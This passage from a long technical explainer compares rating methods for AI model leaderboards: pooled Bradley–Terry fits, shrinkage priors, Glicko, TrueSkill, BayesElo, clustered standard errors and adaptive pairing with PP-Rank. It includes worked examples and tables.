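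In simulations with 50 tasks and 50 competitors, the smallest dataset had 4,000 games, or about three per competitor on each task. Separate Bradley–Terry fits for each task had a typical error of more than 3,500 Elo points, although no simulated ability was more than about 870 points from the average. The errors were probably this large because competitors with only wins or only losses got extreme estimates. The pooled method's error was nearly a hundred times smaller.

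Li and colleagues then used a public set of Arena votes, keeping the 30 most-compared AI models and ten task categories, which left 81,150 games. They drew random subsets of the votes and checked how well each method recovered the top five models on each task.

| Share of votes used | Games per AI model per task | Wrong names in the top five, pooled | Wrong names in the top five, separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|
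| 2% | 11 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 27 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 54 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 108 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 271 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Pooling helps when votes are scarce, but the gain on real data is modest, about the same as from collecting 60% more votes. With 11 games per model on each task, which is too few for any statistical method to do well, both methods get more than half the names wrong.

The comparison is also biased in two opposing ways. Nobody knows the true top five, so Li and colleagues used the separate fits on all the votes as the reference. This favours the separate fits, especially at 50%, where the data being tested makes up half of the reference data. But they also chose the number of abilities using the same reference, which favours the pooled method. The results at 2% to 10% are the most trustworthy because those subsets overlap least with the reference.

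The method also gives more definite results for individual AI models. In 87% of cases across the ten tasks, it could determine from all the votes whether Gemini 2.5 Pro belonged in the top ten, compared with 61% for the separate fits.

None of this quite tests the case of a newcomer. Li and colleagues reduced every AI model's votes equally, whereas a new model has few games while established models have many. Their mathematical guarantees also assume that every pair of models meets at a broadly similar rate on every task. A newcomer should still benefit in principle, because all its games go towards estimating three abilities rather than ten separate ratings, but the paper does not measure by how much.

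### When is shrinkage fair to a newcomer?

The objection to shrinkage is that it can lower a model's rating just because the model is new. If two AI models have won the same share of games against the same opponents, but one has 50 votes and the other has 50,000, the prior in the earlier example puts the model with 50 votes 23 points behind.

Whether shrinkage is unfair to newcomers depends on where the prior is centred. If newcomers are spread around that centre, most of those that look excellent after 50 votes have been lucky, and their unshrunk ratings will on average fall by about the amount that shrinkage removes. The shrunk rating is then the best guess, and leaving out shrinkage would be unfair to the veterans. GPT-6 Astra's 33-point fall after its debut in first place is the kind of drop that shrinkage is meant to account for in advance.

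But the average over all the AI models on a leaderboard is a poor centre for new ones. Arena's list goes back to 2023, and a model that a leading company releases today is almost always better than most models on it. A prior centred on that average therefore lowers the ratings of strong newcomers too much, while barely affecting incumbents with tens of thousands of votes. The average for recent newcomers is a better centre. If they typically score 140 points above the list's average, the prior lowers the rating of the model with 50 votes and a raw lead of 150 by less than 2 points.

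A ranking could go further and centre the prior on the rating of the same company's previous model, much as US Chess starts some players from their FIDE ratings. This would probably predict results better, but a start-up's first model and a famous company's tenth could then get identical votes and different ratings, which is a reason not to do it on a public leaderboard. A company choosing which of its own versions to release doesn't have this problem and should use whatever predicts best.

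Pooling across tasks helps generalists but raises a similar problem for specialists. If the shared abilities don't include a mathematical one, a new AI model that is superb at mathematics and ordinary at everything else will have its mathematics rating pulled down until it has played enough mathematics games.

A leaderboard's operators can check its prior against the AI models that joined in the past year. For each model, they can calculate the shrunken rating it would have had after its first few hundred votes and compare that with its current rating, relative to the same opponents. If newcomers rise on average, the prior favours incumbents and its centre is too low, while if they fall, the shrinkage is too weak.

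## Do Glicko, TrueSkill and other Bayesian ratings improve on Elo?

A Bayesian rating system applies a prior before every game, whereas shrinkage applies one once, when a leaderboard fits its ratings. The system stores a mean and a standard deviation for each competitor, which together define a bell curve of plausible strengths. Each result moves the curve and normally narrows it, and the new curve becomes the prior for the next game.

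Elo stores only the mean. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, considers this Elo's fundamental weakness because it treats precise and imprecise ratings the same.

### Glicko, step by step

Glickman's first system, Glicko, dates from the mid-1990s. Each player's rating has a standard deviation, called the rating deviation, or RD. If a player has a rating of 1,500 and an RD of 50, there is about a 95% chance that the player's true strength lies between 1,400 and 1,600. A newcomer usually starts at 1,500 with an RD of 350, which widens that range to about 800 to 2,200.

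The calculation, which Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, sets out in full, starts with a discount for the opponent's uncertainty:

g = 1 / √(1 + 3q² × RD_opponent² / π²), where q = ln 10 / 400 ≈ 0.00576

The discount is close to 1 for a well-measured opponent and 0.67 for one with an RD of 350. It shrinks the rating gap in the formula for the expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g × (R − R_opponent) / 400))

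The player's own RD then falls according to how informative the games were, and the rating moves by an amount that depends on the new RD:

1 / RD_new² = 1 / RD² + q² × sum of g² × E × (1 − E)

R_new = R + RD_new² × q × sum of g × (score − E)

A tie has a score of ½, so Glicko follows the half-point rule. Suppose a newcomer plays one game against a veteran.

| | Newcomer | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Rating and RD before the game | 1,500, RD 350 | 1,700, RD 50 |
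| Discount for the opponent | 0.988 | 0.669 |
| Expected score | 0.243 | 0.684 |
| RD after the game | 266 | 49.8 |
| Change if the newcomer wins | +305 | −6.5 |
| Change if they tie | +104 | −1.8 |
| Change if the veteran wins | −98 | +3.0 |

In Elo's terms, the newcomer has a K of about 400 and the veteran a K of about 10. A win takes the newcomer to 1,805, but that rating is still very uncertain, with an RD of 266. The veteran loses few points because the veteran's own rating is well established and losing to someone of unknown strength is weak evidence. If the opponent had been a 1,500 player with an RD of 50, the veteran would have lost 10.6 points.

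The two expected scores add up to 0.93 instead of 1 because each player's calculation shrinks the rating gap based only on the opponent's uncertainty.

Uncertainty also grows with time. After each rating period, Glicko adds a constant to the variance:

RD_new = √(RD² + c²), up to a maximum of 350

For a chess forecasting contest sponsored by Deloitte and FIDE, Glickman let this growth in RD vary with the player's rating and RD, and estimated it from the games. For a player rated about 2,200, the growth is about 18 points a month, added in quadrature, so an RD of 50 would rise to about 80 after a year without games and to about 200 after ten years. FIDE's K does not adjust for inactivity.

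Glicko can also rate provisional and established players with the same formula. The Free Internet Chess Server (FICS) used to have a separate formula for players with fewer than 20 games. According to FICS's *The glicko rating system*, it now uses one formula for everyone, based on both players' ratings and RDs.

### Glicko-2 and sudden improvement

When a player with a small RD suddenly improves, their rating moves too slowly. Glicko increases every player's variance by the same amount each period. Glicko-2 adds a third number, the volatility, which sets the increase separately for each player.

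The volatility σ rises when results are more surprising than luck and existing uncertainty would explain. Let Δ be the rating change estimated from a period's games alone, and v the variance of that estimate due to luck. The volatility goes up if Δ² is larger than RD² + v + σ², and down if it is smaller. Another constant limits how fast it can change. A player with a run of unexpected wins therefore gets a wider curve and larger rating changes until their results become more predictable.

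Glickman's contest entry has a simpler version of the same idea. If a player's score for the month is more than 1.96 standard deviations above expectation, the system raises the player's RD and recalculates the month's games from the start. In his made-up example, a player rated 2,075 with an RD of 120 scores 5½ out of 6 against opponents rated 2,250 to 2,300. The player's rating rises to 2,265 without the RD increase and to 2,330 with it.

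Volatility is hard to estimate from one game. Glickman, quoted in the Glicko-2 software package glicko2.js, recommends rating periods with an average of at least 10 to 15 games per player.

### TrueSkill and its draw margin

Microsoft built TrueSkill to match players on Xbox Live, where games can involve teams or more than two sides. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel present it as a generalisation of Elo in *TrueSkill(TM)*. For two players it works much like Glicko. It represents each player's skill as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A player's performance in each game is their skill plus normal noise with standard deviation β, and the better performance wins.

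If the two performances differ by less than a set amount ε, the draw margin, the game is a tie. The probability that A wins is

P(A wins) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B − ε) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

This is Glenn and David's threshold model, with the uncertainty about both players' skills added to the noise.

In TrueSkill's usual settings, newcomers start at μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, and β is 4.17. If the draw margin is set so that equally skilled players tie 35% of the time, a win by one newcomer over another moves their means to 29.9 and 20.1 and lowers each σ to 7.1. If they tie, both means stay at 25 and each σ falls further, to 6.5. A tie reduces σ more because it limits the performance gap on both sides, whereas a win limits it on only one.

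TrueSkill's treatment of ties makes sense when a tie means that two players performed almost equally well. On Arena, where the gap between two AI models barely predicts whether they tie, the uncertainty in a TrueSkill rating would shrink too quickly.

### BayesElo and the Rao–Kupper formula

Engine testers have less need for a system that tracks improvement, because a given version of a program always plays at the same strength. Many of them have used BayesElo, a free program by Rémi Coulom that fits one rating per engine to all the games at once. Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating* describes a prior that favours ratings close together, so large gaps need many games. The program puts the winner 82 points ahead after a single win and 338 points ahead after ten wins out of ten. Elostat, an older program, gives a gap of 600 points in both cases.

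BayesElo has one parameter for the advantage of playing White and another, eloDraw, for how common draws are. Ignoring White's advantage, for a rating gap D and an eloDraw of d,

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − D) / 400))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d + D) / 400))

and the rest of the probability goes to draws. If θ = 10^(d/400), the first line is a/(a + θb), which is exactly Rao and Kupper's formula. The forum post by Michel, in *1 draw=1 win + 1 loss (always!)*, reaches the same result from the other direction, showing that

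P(draw) = (10^(d/200) − 1) × P(win) × P(loss)

A draw therefore multiplies the likelihood by the same factors as one win plus one loss, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the ratings. The record of 40 wins, 25 losses and 35 ties counts as 75 wins and 60 losses, scored with the shifted formulas above. In Davidson's model, two draws count as one win plus one loss.

Some of the difference is not visible in BayesElo's printed ratings because they are rescaled. In the forum thread *Derivation of bayeselo formula*, Coulom explains that he scaled them so that, near a gap of zero, they imply the same expected score as ordinary Elo ratings. For the example record, this scaling reduces the Rao–Kupper gap from 60 points to about 52, which is the half-point figure.

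Rao and Kupper's formula may be the wrong one for engines. In the same thread, after seeing draw rates plotted against rating gaps, Coulom wrote that Davidson's model looked clearly better, though he wanted a test on held-out games. Another forum post, *Empirically 1 win + 1 loss ~ 2 draws*, uses 1,000-game matches between engines to estimate how many draws are equivalent to one win plus one loss. Its five estimates range from 1.6 to 2.5 and average 2.04, which is close to the 2 in Davidson's model and far from the 1 in Rao and Kupper's. On Arena's votes, the two formulas did about equally well when each had a single tie parameter.

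### Whole-History Rating

Glicko and TrueSkill never revise old ratings. Coulom gives an example of the problem in *Whole-History Rating*. Two newcomers play each other many times and nobody else, so their relative strength is well estimated, but their strength compared with other players is unknown. One of them then plays established opponents and turns out to be strong. The other must be strong too, but a game-by-game system leaves that player's rating unchanged because it doesn't record how the two ratings depend on each other.

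Whole-History Rating estimates every player's strength on every day they played, using all the games at once, so a new result can change past estimates as well as today's. Its prior treats strength as a random walk, in which the change between two dates is normally distributed with a variance proportional to the number of days between them. On games from KGS, an online server for the board game Go, a variance of 14 squared Elo points a day predicted results best, which gives a standard deviation of about 72 points over a year. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2007) extends TrueSkill in the same way and applies it to the history of chess.

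These systems differ in how they count ties.

| System | What a tie counts as |
|---|---|
| Elo, Glicko, Glicko-2 | Half a point |
| TrueSkill | Two performances within the draw margin (Glenn–David) |
| BayesElo | One win plus one loss (Rao–Kupper) |
| WHR, as published | Not covered, though Coulom says ties are easy to add |
| Glickman's new chess system | A separate outcome, more likely between strong players |

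The last row is a Bayesian system based on the formula Glickman fitted to US Open games. The International Correspondence Chess Federation commissioned it in 2021 and adopted it in 2023, according to Harvard Gazette (2026). The federation's old system dated from the 1980s, and its players now rely heavily on engines. Two strong players very often draw in such games, and the half-point rule does not account for this important pattern.

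### How much more accurate are they?

Coulom ran the most careful comparison, using games from the KGS server. He tuned each system on 726,648 games played up to May 2005, then used it to predict the winner of each of 2,331,757 later games before updating it with the result.

| System | Winners forecast correctly |
|---|---|
| Elo, K = 20 | 55.12% |
| Glicko | 55.52% |
| TrueSkill | 55.54% |
| BayesElo | 55.67% |
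| One fit, with old games losing weight | 55.70% |
| WHR | 55.79% |

Glicko and TrueSkill differ by less than the 0.09 points needed for statistical significance, but both beat Elo by more than that. All the gains are small. The server matches players of similar strength, which makes results hard to predict, but even when accuracy is measured as the margin above the 50% expected from guessing, WHR's margin is only 13% larger than Elo's.

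The fourth row matters most for AI models. BayesElo assumes that players' strength never changes, which is false for people learning Go over two and a half years, but it still beat both game-by-game systems that allow for change. Using all the games at once helped more than tracking each player's progress.

The Deloitte contest led Glickman to tune his system using binomial deviance, which penalises confident wrong forecasts heavily and is a finer measure than the share of winners forecast correctly. He ran the system on 129 months of games and chose the settings that best forecast the next three months, because the contest's test covered the three months after that. The R function *glicko* has defaults set by the same measure on chess data, and its manual page states that Glicko typically predicts better than Elo.

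Tang and colleagues found a much bigger gap on Arena's public votes. Glicko-2, TrueSkill and their version of Bradley–Terry were typically within about half a percentage point of one another, while Elo trailed by a median of 3.6 points.

| Votes on | Elo | Bradley–Terry | Glicko-2 | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models that search the web | 43.9% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| AI models that handle images | 42.8% | 47.0% | 46.9% | 47.2% |

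Most of Elo's deficit probably comes from its step size, K. Tang and colleagues write their Bradley–Terry update as adding η × (result − expected score) to a rating after each vote. This is Elo's update with K = 173.7 × η, except that a tie moves the ratings twice as far. If the code follows the formula, the two systems can differ only in step size and in the weight of ties. Giving ties more weight should not help, since skipping them improved every system on average. Tang and colleagues report tuning the tie margin but not K.

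Setting K too high would do this much damage. At K = 32, chance alone puts two AI models that are truly 50 points apart in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, compared with about 3% at K = 4. The result is evidence against badly tuned Elo, and it is consistent with Coulom's finding that well-tuned Elo is only slightly worse than its rivals.

Priors have a larger effect when games are few. Varin and Firth simulated tournaments in which everyone plays everyone twice, fitted ratings to part of the results and forecast the rest. With 20 competitors and a fifth of the games used for fitting, ratings fitted without a prior gave worse forecasts than the average home advantage alone. A normal prior gave the best forecasts in every setting they tried.

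They also estimate the prior's width from the data. If competitors differ a lot in strength, two results of the same competitor will tend to be both wins or both losses. If 55% of such pairs match, their formula gives a prior with a standard deviation of about 130 Elo points. A leaderboard could use this method to choose how much shrinkage to apply, without assuming that strength changes over time.

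### The order of the games

Like Elo, Bayesian systems that update after each game give ratings that depend on the order of games, and the effect can be worse because their updates are larger. Suppose two AI models start in Glicko with ratings of 1,500 and rating deviations of 350. A wins the first vote, which moves the ratings to 1,662 for A and 1,338 for B. B wins the second vote. Because B was the clear underdog after the first, this vote moves the ratings further, to 1,433 for A and 1,567 for B. Each model has one win, but B is 133 points ahead.

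An exact Bayesian calculation would give A and B equal ratings. To simplify the calculation, Glicko stores each competitor's probability curve separately, which loses the information that A's first rise and B's first fall came from the same vote.

Putting both votes in one rating period removes the problem, because Glicko then compares each competitor's total score with its expected total, and both competitors stay at 1,500. Longer periods make the order of votes matter less but delay rating updates. The best length is a matter of judgement, and the English Chess Federation's *Elo vs Glicko* (2012) noted that nobody had yet determined it for FIDE tournaments.

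### Do they suit AI models?

These systems allow for changes in strength, which makes their ratings needlessly uncertain for an AI model with fixed weights. Suppose a model gets 1,000 votes a day without ties, against opponents with known ratings. If the rating system allows for drift at the rate Coulom found among Go players, the model's RD never falls below about 6 points, because each day adds new uncertainty. A Bradley–Terry fit that assumes constant strength reaches a standard error of 2 points after a month and keeps improving. Uncertainty also shouldn't grow after Arena retires a model from battle, since its weights haven't changed.

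Setting the drift to zero solves this, and the order of the votes then matters less as they accumulate. But the result only approximates a Bradley–Terry fit with a prior, and a leaderboard that stores all its votes can compute the exact fit in seconds. Coulom himself recommends systems with constant strengths for rating computers.

The assumption of constant strength fails when a company alters a hosted AI model. The change is sudden, so a slow random walk describes it badly, and Glicko-2's volatility would rise only after a run of unexpected results. Rating each version separately, as LMSYS did with GPT-4, works better. When voters become harder to please, the results of many pairs change at once. A separate random walk for each AI model describes that poorly, and refitting on recent votes would be simpler and easier to check.

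This is why Arena, the largest leaderboard of its kind, uses none of these systems for its ratings. They make more sense where games arrive one at a time and the site has to pair competitors immediately. For example, TextArena, a collection of text-based games that AI models play against each other and against people, launched in 2025 with live TrueSkill scores. These systems also suit AI agents that keep learning between games, since it is fair to assume that their strength changes.

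### The probability that A is better than B

Unlike a confidence interval, a Bayesian rating gives the probability that A is stronger than B, based on a prior and the games so far. BayesElo can print this probability for every pair. In Coulom's example, an engine rated 120 after 8 games has only a 59% chance of being better than one rated 60 after 4 games.

The 95% interval for Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026 includes zero, which a reader may take to mean that the models are equally strong. If every gap was equally plausible beforehand, there is an 89% probability that Carbon is stronger and a 30% probability that it is stronger by more than 10 points. For someone choosing between two AI models at the same price, 89% is more useful than "not significant", because they have to pick one anyway. The 89% is easy to confuse with the chance that Carbon wins the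 next vote, which is about 51%.

The drawback is that the probability that Carbon is stronger depends on the prior. Gaps between the best AI models are usually small, so a narrow prior is plausible. If the prior for the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points, the probability falls to 86%, and at 5 points it falls to 79%. A leaderboard that publishes such probabilities should state the prior next to them.

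Stopping as soon as the result looks good is still unsafe with this method. With a flat prior, the probability that A is better passes 97.5% exactly when A's lead reaches 1.96 standard errors, so checking repeatedly produces as many false winners as it does with a significance test.

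## What if the games are not independent?

The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts, plus twice the covariance of each pair of parts. The usual formulas for a rating's standard error set these covariances to zero, which is right only if the luck in one game is unrelated to the luck in another.

Games on a leaderboard may not be independent because one person casts many votes, a test reuses a prompt or a chess opening, one AI judge scores every game, or the operator picks the next pairing after seeing earlier results. Most of these make the usual interval too narrow. Engine testers, though, arrange their games so that the dependence justifies a narrower interval.

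### What repeated votes are worth

Suppose 2,000 people each compare the same two AI models five times, which gives 10,000 votes. Votes by the same person have a correlation of ρ, and votes by different people are independent. The variance of the average score is then larger than the usual formula gives by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of votes per person. Each vote has m − 1 others from the same person, and each of those adds ρ times the variance of a single vote. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.4. The effective sample size is 10,000/1.4, or about 7,100 independent votes. The confidence interval should be 18% wider, because √1.4 is 1.18.

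A correlation of 0.1 is not extreme. If the two AI models are evenly matched overall and there are no ties, this correlation implies that A's win rate has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across voters. About two-thirds of voters would pick A between 34% and 66% of the time.

Extra votes from the same people help less and less. At ρ = 0.1, 2,000 people can never provide more information than 20,000 independent votes, however many votes they cast. At the same ρ, the 260 judgements from three colleagues in the earlier example of a sequential test would provide about as much information as 27 independent votes, and more judgements from those three could never raise that above 30.

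When some people vote far more than others, m has to be averaged over votes instead of people, which gives heavy voters more weight. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 votes grouped into sessions, each a continuous conversation that generally comes from one person. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, so the average session had 1.4 votes, but the longest had 118. If all sessions had 1.4 votes, the design effect at ρ = 0.1 would be only 1.04. But 10,000 votes could also come from 6,700 sessions with one vote and 300 with 11. First votes would still make up 70%, but m would be 4.3 and the design effect 1.33.

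### Cluster-robust variance, step by step

In practice nobody has to estimate ρ. A cluster is a group of games that may go the same way, and the cluster-robust variance measures directly how much the games in each cluster moved together. For a single pair of AI models:

1. Calculate each vote's miss, which is its result minus the predicted score.
2. Add up the misses for each voter.
3. Square each voter's total and add up the squares.
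4. Divide by the square of the number of votes.

Suppose 20 people cast five votes each and A wins 60 of the 100. Four people pick A all five times, four pick A four times, and so on down to four who pick A once. The predicted number of wins is 3 per person, so the differences from the prediction are +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, with four people at each. The squared differences add up to 40, and dividing by 100² gives a variance of 0.004 and a standard error of 0.063. The usual formula, which assumes independent votes, gives 0.049.

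A leads by 70 points on the Elo scale. The usual 95% interval runs from 1 to 140, so the lead would count as significant. The clustered interval runs from −19 to 160, which includes zero.

For a leaderboard with many AI models, the sandwich variance keeps the same matrix H and changes only M. To build M, one adds up each voter's contributions before squaring them, instead of squaring each game's contribution separately.

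The cluster bootstrap gives the same answer by simulation. For the example above, it draws 20 voters at random from the 20, with repeats allowed, and takes all five votes from each, counting them twice if the voter was drawn twice. It then refits the ratings. Over a few thousand rounds, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.063. A bootstrap that draws single votes doesn't keep each person's votes together, so it gives 0.049 again.

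Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged AI developers to use clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. The paper covers question-and-answer tests, where several questions may share a reading passage or one question may appear in ten languages. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three such tests.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ usual error | Effective number of questions |
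|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics in many languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |

The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio. DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. Questions about the same passage have a correlation of roughly 0.5 in DROP and about 0.1 in RACE-H.

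There is also a limit to how much repeating a prompt can reduce variance. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, collecting ten answers to each question instead of one cuts the variance by 60%, and collecting an unlimited number would cut it by 67%. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, so only new questions reduce it.

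### Which unit to cluster on

The right cluster is whatever would change if someone repeated the exercise, which means the voter if the result should hold for other people and the prompt if it should hold for other prompts. When each prompt comes from a single voter, as is usual on Arena, clustering by voter covers both because it allows any dependence within a cluster. When 50 voters all judge the same 200 prompts, neither unit contains the other. The usual solution is to add the variance clustered by voter to the variance clustered by prompt, then subtract the ordinary unclustered variance, which the sum counts twice.

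Larger clusters are safer against hidden dependence but leave fewer of them, and the method needs many. It estimates the variance from the spread of the clusters' totals, and three totals give a poor idea of a spread. The estimate is also too small on average, because the fitted score moves towards the totals it is meant to predict. If the clusters are equally large and their totals follow a normal curve, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value this often:

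| Clusters | True coverage with ±1.96 standard errors | Multiplier needed instead of 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 85% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 93% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 94% | 2.01 |

The multipliers in the last column come from Student's t distribution, and they work only if one also multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters. In the example with 20 voters, the two corrections widen the interval to between −28 and 169. Very unequal clusters worsen the problem, since one person with half the votes effectively reduces the number of clusters. The cluster bootstrap has the same weakness. A team with three judges would benefit more from adding judges than from using a better formula.

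### Does Arena cluster its votes?

Arena's rankings apparently don't account for dependence between votes. The example that LMArena published with its Arena-Rank package loads three columns of data, the two AI models and the winner, so the code can't cluster votes by voter or session. The variance formula in the 2024 LMSYS paper also treats each vote as an independent draw, as did the older bootstrap that Clayton sped up. Arena's April 2026 policy identifies Arena-Rank as the ranking pipeline, so the live leaderboard probably works the same way.

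LMArena counted only one vote per session from its new interface when it described the prompts in the 140,000 released votes, to avoid over-representing any one session. But every vote in a session counts towards the ratings. The released data label the sessions, so outsiders could cluster by session.

The omission matters less than the earlier example suggests, because Arena draws a new pair after each vote. The effect on one AI model's rating depends on how many of a person's votes involve that AI model. If someone casts five votes on a site with 50 equally likely AI models, each of the other four votes has a 4% chance of including the same one. At ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 1.016, and the interval is about 1% too narrow. Even if a heavily promoted new AI model appeared in a quarter of all battles, its design effect would be only 1.1. A taste for long answers also links a person's votes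 on different AI models, but it affects a rating only through the opponents' ratings and largely averages out.

When a team compares two versions of its own product, every vote is about the same pair, so the full design effect applies.

Votes within a session are also dependent in a way that clustering cannot fix. After each vote, Arena gives the winning answer to the next two models as the conversation so far, so the result of the first vote affects the second. LMArena compared ratings based only on first votes with ratings based on all votes. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on the second vote, but by much less when the previous winner was also a Gemini model.

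Clustering would widen the intervals around these ratings but not change the ratings. Using only first votes would remove the effect, but it would make the intervals about 20% wider and ignore how well AI models carry on a conversation, which users presumably care about.

Repeated prompts are a minor issue on Arena because users write their own. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the same prompt almost never recurs across pairs of AI models. The exceptions are popular prompts that many people paste in, and Arena strengthened its deduplication in July 2025 to limit their influence.

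LMSYS also developed a check for voters who seem to behave abnormally. It calculates how unusual each vote is compared with past votes on the same pair of models, then combines those values across the person's votes into a single test. Fishtest screens its volunteers' computers on the same principle, using a chi-squared test. Such checks catch vote-riggers and faulty machines, but clustered intervals are still needed to account for honest voters with strong tastes.

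### When judges differ

When one AI judge scores every game, all the games belong to a single cluster. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* is a typical case. GPT-4 compared the answers of 72 AI models with those of an older GPT-4 version on the same 500 prompts, so any feature of an answer that GPT-4 tends to favor affects all the results.

Suppose A's average score against B varies between AI judges with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the question is which answers good judges prefer in general, using a single judge causes an error of about 35 Elo points. Chance in 500 games without ties adds about 16 points. Playing 50,000 games would reduce the error from chance to less than 2 points, but it would not reduce the error from using one judge, which can't be measured without a second judge.

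Human voters differ as well, and a rating model can allow for that. In am-ELO, a rating model from 2025, each voter has a number c that multiplies the rating gap:

P(voter picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−c × (R_A − R_B) / 400))

When c is 1, this is the ordinary Elo formula. At a 100-point gap, a voter with c = 1 picks the stronger AI model 64% of the time, one with c = 2 picks it 76% of the time, and one with c = 0 picks it 50% of the time. Fitting each voter's c along with the ratings gives careless voters less influence.

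The idea suits a panel of paid raters who each judge hundreds of games. It is much harder to apply on Arena, where users had cast an average of 2.7 votes each as of January 2024, because three votes are far too few to estimate c. The number also measures agreement with other voters, so a doctor who spots a dangerous error that most people miss would look unreliable. am-ELO also assumes that voters are judging one shared order with varying consistency, so if they disagree because their tastes differ, their votes remain correlated.

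### Pairings that depend on earlier results

Suppose a newcomer is exactly as good as its opponent. The operator arranges one game, drops the newcomer if it loses, and arranges a second game if it wins. Half the time the newcomer ends with a score of 0%. A quarter of the time it wins both games, and a quarter of the time it wins one of two. Its average final score is 37.5%, although its true score is 50%. The average is too low because the operator arranges a second game only after a win, so a lucky first win can be offset but an unlucky first loss cannot.

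Leaderboards have reasons to adapt their pairings. Close rivals need more votes, new models need them quickly, and users prefer to see good answers. Under the 2024 rule at LMSYS, the chance of drawing a pair was proportional to how much one more vote would narrow that pair's confidence interval. If two pairs had equally variable results, one with 100 votes was about eight times as likely to be drawn as one with 400, so the rule tended to even out the vote counts.

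Chatbot Arena adopted the remedy in 2024. It weights each game by one divided by the chance of drawing that pair, given everything that had happened before the game. In the example, if a loser got a second game 10% of the time, that game would count ten times. If a loser had no chance of a second game, there would be no game to weight, so every pair must keep some minimum chance of being drawn.

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, combine these weights with an AI judge, which is cheaper than human votes but biased. Their method, PP-Rank, uses the judge to make the estimates more precise and the human votes to remove the judge's bias.

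The estimate of a single pair's win rate uses the AI judge's predictions of the human vote, both on the prompts people voted on and on a large pool of prompts nobody voted on. Suppose the judge predicts a 70% win rate for A on the unvoted pool and 71% on the voted prompts, where people gave A only 60%. The judge overestimates A's win rate by 11 points on the voted prompts, so the estimate is 70 − 11 = 59%. This is more precise than using the human votes alone when the judge predicts votes well, because the difference between vote and prediction then varies less than the vote itself.

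The full method does this for all pairs at once within the Bradley–Terry fit and weights the corrections by one over the pairing probability. It also multiplies the judge's predictions by a number λ chosen from the data to minimize the variance. If the judge is uninformative, λ is near 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the weighted human votes. In large samples, adding the judge therefore shouldn't reduce overall precision.

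To test the method, Sargent and colleagues simulated a leaderboard with ten AI models that had all answered the same set of about 64,000 prompts. A reward model, an AI system that scores answers, stood in for the voters and declared a tie when two scores were close. Each run had 10,000 simulated votes and 30,000 prompts with only the judge's predictions. The table gives the lowest coverage among the 45 rating gaps, for intervals that should contain the true gap 90% of the time. Under every pairing rule, one pair in ten was chosen completely at random.

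| Pairing rule | Human votes, no weights | Human votes, weighted | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current top five | 40% | 88% | 88% |
| Favours closely rated AI models | 50% | 87% | 88% |
| LMSYS's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Favours the top 30%, similar to Arena's 2025 policy | 72% | 88% | 88% |

Ignoring the pairing rule does no harm under LMSYS's rule, which spreads votes almost evenly, but gives very poor results when most games involve the current leaders. The Bradley–Terry formula does not fit the simulated votes exactly, so the unweighted fit mostly reflects the pairs that met most often. In all four cases, the lowest coverage for an interval based only on the judge's predictions was 0%.

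When pairings were concentrated on the top five models, PP-Rank's intervals were 19% narrower than those from weighted human votes. Narrowing them that much would otherwise take about 50% more votes. Another experiment tested how often each method established which AI model was best. Random pairing did so in 38% of runs, choosing pairings to answer that question did so in 52%, and combining those pairings with PP-Rank did so in 74%.

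The gains on a real site may be smaller because an AI system simulated the voters, and an AI judge probably predicts another AI system's preferences more easily than people's. In a separate simulation of the cost of running the AI models, PP-Rank saved 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with a mediocre one and almost nothing with a useless one. The method also assumes that each prompt and vote is independent of the previous ones. It allows pairings to depend on past results, but it doesn't account for one person voting 118 times.

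### Two games from one opening

Chess engines usually start their test games from a set opening position, and some openings favour White. Fishtest plays each opening twice, with the patched version as White in one game and Black in the other. According to Stockfish, Fishtest then classifies each pair of games by one of five outcomes: two losses, a loss and a draw, an even pair (two draws, or a win and a loss), a win and a draw, or two wins. The older analysis counted single games, each with three possible outcomes.

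To see what the pairs gain, suppose the two versions are equally strong. In a given opening, White's expected score is ½ + b, so the patched version expects ½ + b as White and ½ − b as Black. If a share t of games are draws, the three-outcome variance per game is (1 − t)/4. Part of that variance is luck within each game. The rest, which equals the average of b², comes from the openings, because expected scores differ from one game to the next. In a pair, the two expected scores add up to 1 whatever the opening, so that part disappears:

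five-outcome variance per game = (1 − t)/4 − average of b²

Suppose White wins 60% of games, draws 38% and loses 2% in every opening, and that the two games of a pair are otherwise independent. On average, 10,000 pairs would produce the following results.

| Result for the patched version | Points | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two losses | 0 | 120 |
| A loss and a draw | ½ | 2,356 |
| An even pair | 1 | 5,048 |
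| A win and a draw | 1½ | 2,356 |
| Two wins | 2 | 120 |

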